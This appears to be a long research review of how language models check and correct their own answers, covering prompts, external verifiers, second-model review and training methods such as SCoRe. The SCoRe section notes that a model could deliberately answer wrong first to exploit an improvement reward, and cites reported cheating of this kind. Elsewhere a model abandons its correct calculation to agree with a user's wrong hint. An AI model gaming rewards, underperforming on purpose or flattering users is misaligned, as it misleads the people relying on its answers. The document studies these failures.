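On SAT, Claude first solved 177 of 234 puzzles. The review fixed 42 of the 57 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, so r = 73.7% and b = 0:

gain = 0.244 × 0.737 − 0.756 × 0 = 0.18

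On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude first answered 140 of 400 questions correctly. The review fixed 51 answers and spoiled 53, which are 12.75% and 13.25% of all the questions. As shares of the 260 wrong answers and the 140 right ones, they give r = 19.6% and b = 37.9%:

gain = 0.65 × 0.196 − 0.35 × 0.379 = −0.005

So the review changed more than a third of Claude's right answers to wrong ones. The total barely changed because Claude had few right answers to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started at 75% accuracy would drop by more than 23 percentage points.

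Review can raise a model's score even while spoiling most of its right answers. On HLE, Claude's score rose from 22 right answers out of 200 to 27 after review. Claude changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. If Claude had ignored its first answers and tried each question again with a 13.5% chance of being right (27 out of 200), we would expect it to keep about 3 right answers and fix about 24 wrong ones. That is close to what happened, so the review seems to have worked largely as a second attempt.

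### Why checkable answers help

A correct solution to a SAT puzzle passes every check, so a careful review gives the model no reason to change it. When a solution is wrong, it fails a particular condition, which gives the model a place to look. An easy check can therefore both raise the fix rate and lower the spoil rate. Four of the five models spoiled less than 1% of their right answers on SAT. Mistral Large, the weakest of the five on this task, spoiled about 6%.

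Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH. They had two other language models rate how easy each of the 23 tasks was to verify and how much reasoning it required, then compared the ratings with the average gain from review. Both ratings correlated with the gain (0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank). Review raised scores by 16.2 points on a set of logic puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 on movie recommendations, which had low ratings on both measures. But the task rated easiest to verify gained only 3.1 points, and a geometry task that required a lot of reasoning lost 2.1. For two of the five models taken alone, the correlation with ease of verification was not statistically significant.

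Most diagnoses are harder to check than a SAT puzzle. The model can confirm that reflux fits the meal and the normal tracing, but several dangerous diagnoses fit them too, and no list of conditions settles which is right. A review can still catch a contradiction or a neglected fact, but it can't show that the diagnosis is correct the way checking 40 conditions shows that a puzzle's solution is correct.

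The study's gains are hard to interpret because the opening BBEH prompt asked for an exact short answer or a single letter, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task, but permission to reason at length can improve answers on its own.

Second, the study didn't compare review with majority voting, which might have improved results on BBEH and HLE as much or more with the same three calls. Voting would work poorly on SAT because a puzzle can have many correct solutions, so correct answers needn't match. The SAT result is therefore the study's best evidence that review adds something beyond another attempt, though a short program could check SAT solutions without error.

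### Whether stronger models correct less

DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models Li tested, fixed the smallest share of its errors, which suggests a limit on how much review can help good models. Li's explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is that stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so more of their errors come from misreading the problem or reasoning about it badly. When the models classified their own errors, GPT-3.5 attributed 62% to calculation, while DeepSeek attributed 77% to setup or logic. With up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, while DeepSeek fixed only 20%.

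This evidence is weak because there were few DeepSeek errors and the models labelled their own errors. Li also tested only wrong answers, so the extra rounds could not make a model abandon a right one. In real use, each round could.

Stav and colleagues' more recent results give mixed support to the idea that a strong model's errors are hard for it to correct. On short-answer BBEH, Gemini Pro was by far the most accurate model and fixed only 9% of its errors, while the others fixed between 14% and 24%. But on multiple-choice BBEH it fixed 25%, the second-highest share, and on SAT it fixed all seven of its errors. How hard a strong model's errors are to correct seems to depend on the task.

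The strong model, Gemini Pro, had a clearer advantage in keeping its right answers. It changed 0.5% of them to wrong ones on short-answer BBEH and 3.5% on multiple-choice BBEH, where Claude changed 37.9% of its own. This may be why Gemini Pro never lost accuracy, even though it had few errors to fix and its gains were small. Stav and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains: strong models may already correct themselves while they reason. Reasoning models learn to do some of this in training, so asking them to check again may add little.

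### Errors in the model's own text

A model may also fail to correct an error it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error, 1 + 1 = 3, either in text labelled as the user's message or in text labelled as the model's own unfinished reply, which the model could then continue. A model that corrects the user but leaves the error in its own reply clearly has the knowledge to correct it.

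Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own text ÷ success with the error in the user's text)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is its own instead of the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 21% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

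Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% correct to 86.8%, about the same as with reasoning on. The model could already correct these errors, and one added word was enough to trigger the correction. However, every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so these figures don't measure the spoil rate, which matters in ordinary use because "Wait" would follow right answers too.

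In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and then let the first model continue. All seven models recovered at least some of the time without a prompt to check. Some wrote phrases such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". The researchers conclude that models may be better at correcting themselves than most research suggests.

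The two sets of results differ less than they seem to. On GSM8K, the inserted error lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 96.4% to 43.1% and the small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%. Only R1, a reasoning model, stayed close to its original score, falling from 96.4% to 89.3%. Silver and colleagues emphasise that recovery happens at all, while Tsui emphasises how much more often models correct the same error in a user's message. The setups may also explain part of the difference. In Tsui's simplest cases, the wrong answer was already complete, so the model could just stop. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, it had to continue an unfinished solution, which gave it more chances to detect the error.

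Inserted errors also differ from a model's real ones because someone else wrote them, so the model often knows enough to spot them. Its real errors may come from lacking that knowledge. Tsui tested this by taking errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showing them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of real errors that a model could have caught, but it is far below 64.5%.

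Even so, showing the model its answer as someone else's work is easy. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes starting a new session for the review, so that the model reads the answer as outside text. According to the paper, this should avoid the blind spot, but the paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Stav and colleagues' "another player" prompts use a similar method, though their experiment didn't isolate its effect.

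### Signs that a review is failing

A very high revision rate is one sign that a review is doing harm, because a reviewer that replaces every answer isn't separating good ones from bad. In Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of cases, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. But a high revision rate doesn't prove harm. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and improved, probably because an acceptable clue can still leave room for a better one. On questions with one right answer, changing 85% of the answers would be more worrying if most of them were right to begin with.

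When a model changes almost none of its answers, the review has almost no effect. Mistral changed 0.0% of its Wordle guesses, but its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003. The review can't have caused that drop, so the drop gives an idea of how much scores can vary by chance.

Some models become too cautious when they review their own answers. Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, had models draft a reply as a helpful assistant and then criticise it as an evaluator, using ideas from law, ethics or psychology. The same sceptical approach that improved truthfulness by 6.12% made results on a test of bias 6.10% worse, because the models switched to neutral answers even when the context supported a conclusion. Testing a review prompt only on questions where scepticism helps would miss this problem.

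Another sign is that the revision repeats the original mistake. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and the models couldn't copy questions from the test.

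Three of the eight models also judged the questions. When a question was rejected, the model that submitted it had to explain what was wrong with it and try again. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but it couldn't have fallen, because only rejected questions got another attempt. The models also had outside help, since the judges told them which questions had failed. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as the first, but chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of fault were so common. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly claimed that it wasn't part of the test, and submitted it again with the same justification after it was rejected.

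Weatherhead and colleagues also included a condition in which the models replaced the rejected questions without reflecting on them. This worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection, writing keywords and writing step-by-step instructions for themselves. The third kind, writing an explanation of the failure, worked somewhat better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for six of the eight models. A plain retry is therefore a useful control for any review prompt.

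## Checking against tools, sources and a second model

A model that reviews its answer without external feedback may confirm its own mistake. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a case study of mathematical work with AI, describes a model that gave a wrong formula with complete confidence and then confirmed it when asked to verify it. The model recognised the error only after seeing explicit counterexamples, cases where the formula gives the wrong result. Anyone can compute such a case without relying on the formula, so the review no longer depends on the model's original judgement.

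Some kinds of external feedback are more independent of the model than others. A proof checker applies fixed rules and has nothing in common with the model. A retrieved document comes from outside, but the model still has to interpret it. A fresh copy of the model has the same training, and a different model may have learned many of the same mistakes. More independent checks tend to apply to fewer questions.

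### Proof checkers and program tests

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, so an invalid proof can pass only if Lean itself has a fault. But Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the intended one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes an AI system that correctly solved a problem as the mathematician Paul Erdős had worded it in a paper. Experts then pointed out that this wording didn't express the problem Erdős intended, but Lean would still have accepted a formal proof of it.

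Formal proofs are also expensive to produce. Very little research mathematics exists in Lean, so a model working in it has fewer known results to build on. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems with a budget of $300 per problem and formally verified every solution. At a success rate of 3% per attempt, each solved problem would cost about $10,000, including both finding and checking the proof.

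The usual way to check software is to run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. If those answers are correct, a failed test means the program is wrong, but a passed test shows only that it works on the inputs tested.

Suppose a hospital asks a model for a program that calculates the dose of a medicine. The rule is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. The model writes:

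```python
def dose(weight_kg):
    return 15 * weight_kg
```

It then tests the program on patients who weigh 20, 40 and 60 kg, and the program gives the correct doses of 300, 600 and 900 mg. In its self-audit, the model approves the program and cites these tests as evidence. But the program doesn't apply the maximum dose of 1,000 mg, so it gives 1,200 mg for an 80-kg patient. It is wrong for everyone over about 67 kg, and no test patient was that heavy.

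This outcome is unsurprising if the model wrote both the program and the tests. A model that overlooks the maximum when writing the program will probably overlook it again when choosing the tests, so the check still depends on the original judgement. It is safer to write the tests from the specification, before the program exists, with at least one test for every requirement. A test with an 80-kg patient would then fail because the program returns 1,200 instead of 1,000, which would reveal the missing rule. Running such tests takes very little effort, and most of the work is in deciding what to test and finding the right answers.

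### Calculators and retrieved documents

A calculator can catch arithmetic errors, but it can't show whether the model chose the right calculation. In the dosing example, it would confirm only that 15 × 80 is 1,200. Larger numerical checks can also miss errors if they cover too few cases. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a simulation may support a false claim if it runs with only one random starting point. Some of the project's own simulations had this limitation.

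*CRITIC* (2023) was an early method for reviewing answers with tools. It follows Self-Refine's cycle of critique and revision, but the model first checks its answer with a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and bases the critique on the result. The cycle ends when the model judges the answer correct or after a set number of rounds. The method needs no extra training because examples in the prompt show the model what to do. But the model still writes the critique, so it can misread a search result or stop too soon.

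Retrieved documents can correct a model's factual errors. For the man with chest pain, a guideline could correct a mistake about how troponin behaves. But a document can be out of date or describe a different kind of patient, and the search only helps if the model looks up the right thing. Each search also takes time and gives the model more text to read.

Documents can cause false alarms too. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI agent was checking a valid proof when a web search returned a different version of one of the proof's formulas. The agent marked the step as flawed because of the mismatch, then correctly withdrew the objection. But the researchers had already given it a sketch of a reference solution and an assumption that the proof left unstated. Without that help, it had failed to validate the proof in three attempts.

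### A fresh copy of the model

The easiest independent reviewer to set up is the same model in a new session. It can't correct gaps in the model's knowledge, but it hasn't seen the reasoning that led to the answer, so it may be less likely to defend that answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared this kind of review with ordinary self-review and with review by other models.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Reviewers then listed the problems they found. Those in new sessions saw only the finished work. The table shows recall (the share of planted errors found), precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error) and F1, which combines the two.

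| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review. None of the other models differed significantly from the fresh session. The precision figures are probably too low, because reviewers received no credit for finding real errors that nobody had planted. The reviewers only listed problems, so the experiment measures only detection.

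The comparison with self-review is also fragile. Song excluded one of the three self-review runs because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they may not have been the model's real output. The updated version of *Cross-Context Review*, Song's earlier paper on the same reviews, reports that the fresh session's advantage would have been statistically significant with that run included. The automatic matching may also have favoured some reviewers, because it compared their findings with Korean text and many of the fresh-session reviews were in English.

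A fresh reviewer misses errors that only the earlier conversation would reveal. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds. If the design document specifies five minutes, a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation has no reason to object.

Farrag planted nine errors in each of 47 software design documents and gave the documents to Claude Opus in new sessions, either alone or with the conversation that had supposedly produced them. Some of the errors were omitted decisions. With the conversation, Claude found 94.8% of these, compared with 62.4% without it. It also found 98.3% of the conflicts with requirements that appeared only in the conversation, compared with 0.2% without it, though Farrag had chosen those conflicts to be invisible in the document.

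Claude found 87.5% of the errors visible in the document when it saw the conversation and 88.4% when it didn't. This gives little sign that seeing the conversation made Claude defend the work, which we would expect to make it miss more of these errors, even though the prompt presented the conversation as Claude's own. Another session had scripted the conversations, so they may have had less influence than the long exchanges behind real work. Still, the result suggests giving a fresh reviewer the requirements and the evidence, even when leaving out the first answer's reasoning. For the patient with chest pain, that means giving the reviewer the full notes, including when each blood sample was taken.

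More elaborate reviews don't necessarily find more errors. Farrag also tested a five-stage review that Google had released as a plugin. Given only the document, the plugin typically took 9 minutes and found 44.9% of the planted errors, while a single review took less than 2 minutes and found 50.4%. Three single reviews together found 54.4% and were faster than the plugin, but they gave the developer about 69 findings to read, including duplicates.

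### A different model

A different model may have learned something that the first one didn't. In Song's experiment, a fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. Part of the improvement probably came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance.

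The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in this comparison and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, we would expect them to share about 54 (150 × 94/150 × 86/150), but they shared 65. Some errors are hard for any reviewer, which would produce this pattern even if the models had nothing in common.

Models may also share specific mistakes. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If wrong answers on a four-option question were random, that would happen a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more closely correlated, so agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence than it appears. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that a verifier's failure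 to refute a claim doesn't show that the claim is true, because both models may accept the same flawed step.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models also tend to rate their own outputs more highly than other text, and can recognise which outputs are theirs. Starting a new session removes the authorship label but not the style, so the preference may persist. In debates between models, though, labels seem to matter a great deal. *Cross-Context Review* cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which removing speaker labels reduced a measure of this bias from 0.608 to 0.024 for one model. Hiding who wrote each answer is therefore an easy precaution, and a different model is a better judge when one of the answers is the first model's own.

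A second model also raises false alarms. In Song's experiment, about 9% of these false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those cases the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Using another company's model can also mean sending it private material, such as a patient's notes.

Anyone using several reviewers also has to record when one fails to respond. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that sent each proof to three models for approval. In one case, two models rejected a wrong proof for mathematical reasons and the third returned a technical error. The system recorded the error as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. Song's records had the opposite problem, since 14 failed calls were originally recorded as reviews that had found nothing wrong.

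### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

A reviewer can also check whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, without knowing the right answer. Chang and Geng (2026) tested this in *RAudit* by giving models 500 grade-school maths problems, each with a wrong answer offered as a hint. One model calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor, another language model, pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45.

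The wrong hints lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%. Every other model improved too. But in the published example, the audit also included an instruction not to prioritise outside hints. Every hint in the experiment was wrong, so advice to distrust them could only help. We don't know how often it would make a model reject a correct hint.

Results were worse on questions about cause and effect. The strongest audit gave the model the type of reasoning error it had made and required it to draw a diagram of the causes before answering. It detected 77% to 91% of the errors, but the models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. Their spoil rates were 21% to 32%. Llama gained 9.7 points overall, while GPT-4o lost 2.2.

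This kind of audit can't catch a mistake that the reasoning and the answer share. If a model reasons that a normal early troponin test rules out a heart attack and then diagnoses reflux, the diagnosis follows from the reasoning, and both are wrong. Chang and Geng found 51 causal questions on which no audit helped any of the models, because the reasoning looked sound but led to the wrong answer.

### Generating, verifying and revising proofs

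Some research systems use separate components for generating, verifying and revising. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, does this for mathematics. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes the process. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a verifier checks it for flaws. If the proof passes, Aletheia returns it. If it needs minor fixes, a reviser edits it and sends it back to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also report that it has found no solution. It can search the web, but all its components run on Gemini, so most of its checking depends on the model that wrote the proof.

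Feng, Trinh and colleagues measured how often the verifier approved bad proofs. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia on 700 problems that an online database of Erdős's questions listed as open, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them:

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
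| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two-thirds of the graded answers that the verifier had approved were wrong. The verifier could still have rejected most of the wrong answers it saw. On problems this hard, most attempts fail, so even a fairly good verifier will approve more wrong proofs than right ones. Suppose Aletheia had written correct proofs for 70 of the 700 problems, and the verifier approved 90% of the correct proofs and 22% of the wrong ones. It would then have approved 63 correct proofs and about 139 wrong ones, close to the actual result. The real rates are unknown because nobody graded the answers that Aletheia held back.

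On the Lean community (2026) forum, Joseph Myers argued that having AI systems formalise their own proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones. It would help less in judging whether a proof had solved an interesting problem. That judgement took people the longest, because they had to work out what each question meant and search for earlier solutions.

Another design splits the verifier's work between two agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent breaks a proof into parts and flags possible errors, and another judges whether each error is real and how serious it is. The first agent can flag many possible errors without causing many false alarms, because the second checks each one separately. Confirming an error is often easier than finding it. Developers can also train a model specifically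 as a verifier, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2.

Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two versions with different underlying models. Both offered answers to the same six problems and none to the other four. By majority opinion, the experts consulted, some of whom were affiliated with Google, judged four of one version's answers correct and five of the other's.

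At least one version answered each problem correctly, so the team reports six solved. But the researchers used their own expertise to choose which answer to present. On one problem, a further automated check marked a proof as fixable and the model revised it, but experts still found a critical flaw. The other version's proof was correct, but mathematicians were needed to determine which proof was right.

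## Training models to find and fix their own mistakes

Prompts and outside verifiers leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train a model to correct itself. The obvious way is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of corrected mistakes for the model to imitate. Each example contains a question, a wrong answer and a corrected answer. Training makes the model more likely to write the corrected answer when given the question and the wrong answer.

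### Why imitating corrections is not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They took the training examples from the model's output. One method, STaR, kept only the examples in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which the first and second answers were both right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone.

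The table shows accuracy before and after the model reviewed its answers, along with fix and spoil rates calculated from the paper's figures. The last row is SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed instead.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
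| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

When imitation helped, it mainly taught the model not to change its answers. Pair-SFT cut the spoil rate from 30.0% to 6.9% but barely raised the fix rate, and when right answers were added to the training data, the review had no effect on accuracy. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for this pattern, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then make small edits or none.

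The other problem is distribution shift, where the mistakes in the training examples differ from the ones the model makes later. The examples come from the model as it was before training, and training changes its answers. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

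Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift, because the model trains on answers it has just written, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by correcting its first answer or by getting it right the first time and repeating it, and repeating is easier to learn.

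### A reward for improving between attempts

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) is meant to discourage a model from simply repeating its first answer. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to the original model's. The model can't score better by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes in its second.

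In the second stage, both answers earn rewards. Let R₁ and R₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second answer then earns

R₂ + α(R₂ − R₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally greater than 1. With α = 10, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 10. A model that only repeats itself never gets the bonus.

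A model could learn to exploit this reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Counting the reward for the first answer, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn 2. This exploit doesn't seem to have occurred on MATH, where first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. But *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports this kind of cheating during the development of a related method, so anyone who rewards a model for improving should also track its first answers.

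The SCoRe-trained model answered 300 of the 500 test problems correctly on its first try. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 29 wrong ones and made 7 right ones wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, review raised a SCoRe-trained model's score from 52.4% to 64.6% and the original model's from 53.7% to 56.7%.

Kumar and colleagues describe the MATH result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. This is the difference between the original model, which lost 11.2 points when it reviewed its answers, and SCoRe, which gained 4.4. Not asking the original model for a review would have avoided its loss. A stricter comparison is with the same model trained to give a single good answer, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher, but required an extra attempt.

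SCoRe also did better than ordinary majority voting, raising accuracy by 10.5 points with 16 solutions per problem and one revision of each, compared with 7.4 points for a vote among 32 solutions. Both parts of the design seem to matter, because the gain from review fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

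### What has followed SCoRe

Researchers have since applied two-attempt training to other tasks. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model needs some ability to begin with. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning on models that reasoned poorly in Korean neither taught them to correct themselves in Korean nor improved their reasoning much. We would expect this, because a reward can only strengthen corrections that the model already makes sometimes.

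Abbasloo and Cheng used SCoRe to train two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and tested whether it helped them handle objections. Each model answered a question, wrote the strongest case it could against its answer, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the average accuracy of the first and final answers on nine benchmarks. "Accuracy only" is ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers.

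| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| Accuracy only | 54.1% → 50.1% | 37.0% → 23.1% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

SCoRe still lost accuracy, but its training had used only a general instruction to look for errors and had never included an argument against its answer. Self-Disagreement, Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, trains the model on this exchange. The model must decide whether the objection is right before it gives its final answer. It is rewarded for a correct first answer, a correct judgment of the objection and a correct final answer, and penalized for abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a valid objection. It gets no reward for the objection itself, so it has no incentive to write weak ones.

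Even so, the exchange added less than a point to the first answer. The main benefit was that the model no longer abandoned right answers during the exchange. Training also made the model less likely to change its answers in general. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and the same objections, the original model kept 53.4% of the right answers against wrong objections and accepted 84.0% of the right objections. After Self-Disagreement, the figures were 89.4% and 58.3%. The average of the two rates rose by about five points, so the model got better at telling right objections from wrong ones, but it also rejected many more of the right ones.

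### How reflection appeared without anyone teaching it

Reasoning models write remarks like "wait, let me check that" even without training on two-attempt tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how this behavior arose in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format.

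For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format. The correct attempts each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes all the text in the correct attempts more likely and all the text in the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that include a recheck are correct more often, rechecking becomes more common, even though nobody asked for it. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

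During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to compare alternative solutions and question its earlier steps. DeepSeek-AI calls a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" an "aha moment". In the published example, the model stops halfway through an equation and starts again.

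Reflection may not have caused the rise in accuracy, because everything else the model did was improving too. Useful and useless checks also earn the same reward. If a model reaches the right answer and then checks it three times, all three checks get the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. Training could therefore reinforce pointless checking along with useful checking.

### What the reflection contributes

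Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used another language model to find every place where a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. Human readers checked a sample of these places and judged that the model had identified 94% of them correctly.

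More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where errors were more likely.

The 90% figure is not as bad as it seems, because these models were often right the first time, and a good check should confirm a right answer. Reflection can also remove a large share of the remaining errors while raising accuracy by only a few percentage points. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its text became 29.9% shorter and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its error rate therefore rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, which suggests that reflection had been removing about a fifth of the errors. Some of the lost accuracy may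 have come from the answer-detecting program stopping the model too soon.

Some reflection does seem to be unnecessary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models tend to give the word "wait" a lower probability when the check that follows only repeats what they have already established. Blocking the word when its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy.

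*First Try Matters* doesn't count corrections that a model makes before it reaches an answer, and those may be more useful. In a test described in *FoE* (2026), researchers inserted a prompt telling the model it had made an error. During the first solution, models corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In most other cases, they changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. After the first solution, these false corrections and refusals to correct were the most common responses.

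Not all the evidence on early corrections is favourable. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely changed their approach partway through a chain of thought, and that solutions with such a change were generally less accurate. This held throughout training and for more capable models from outside the experiment. Models may change approach mainly when a problem is already going badly, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing approach does harm.

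### Whether reflection helps during training instead

Models trained on long, reflective solutions do much better, which is odd if reflection rarely changes an answer. One possible explanation is that training on reflective examples improves the first answer. Kang and colleagues tested this by making six training sets, with solutions cut off after the first through sixth time they reached an answer. They then trained two models on each set, keeping the total amount of text the same.

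Models trained on the most reflective examples were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective, even though the reflective set covered about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better use of reflection accounted for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflective solutions exposes the model to several ways to approach the same problem. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against other explanations.

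They also varied the share of examples in which reflection corrected a mistake, from none to all of them. This had no consistent effect on the chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one, which stayed between about 4% and 6%. But the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models were trained on examples from Qwen3-8B, so the mistakes in them were not their own. Kumar and colleagues' work on distribution shift suggests that such training would help little, so this result is weak evidence that correction can't be taught.

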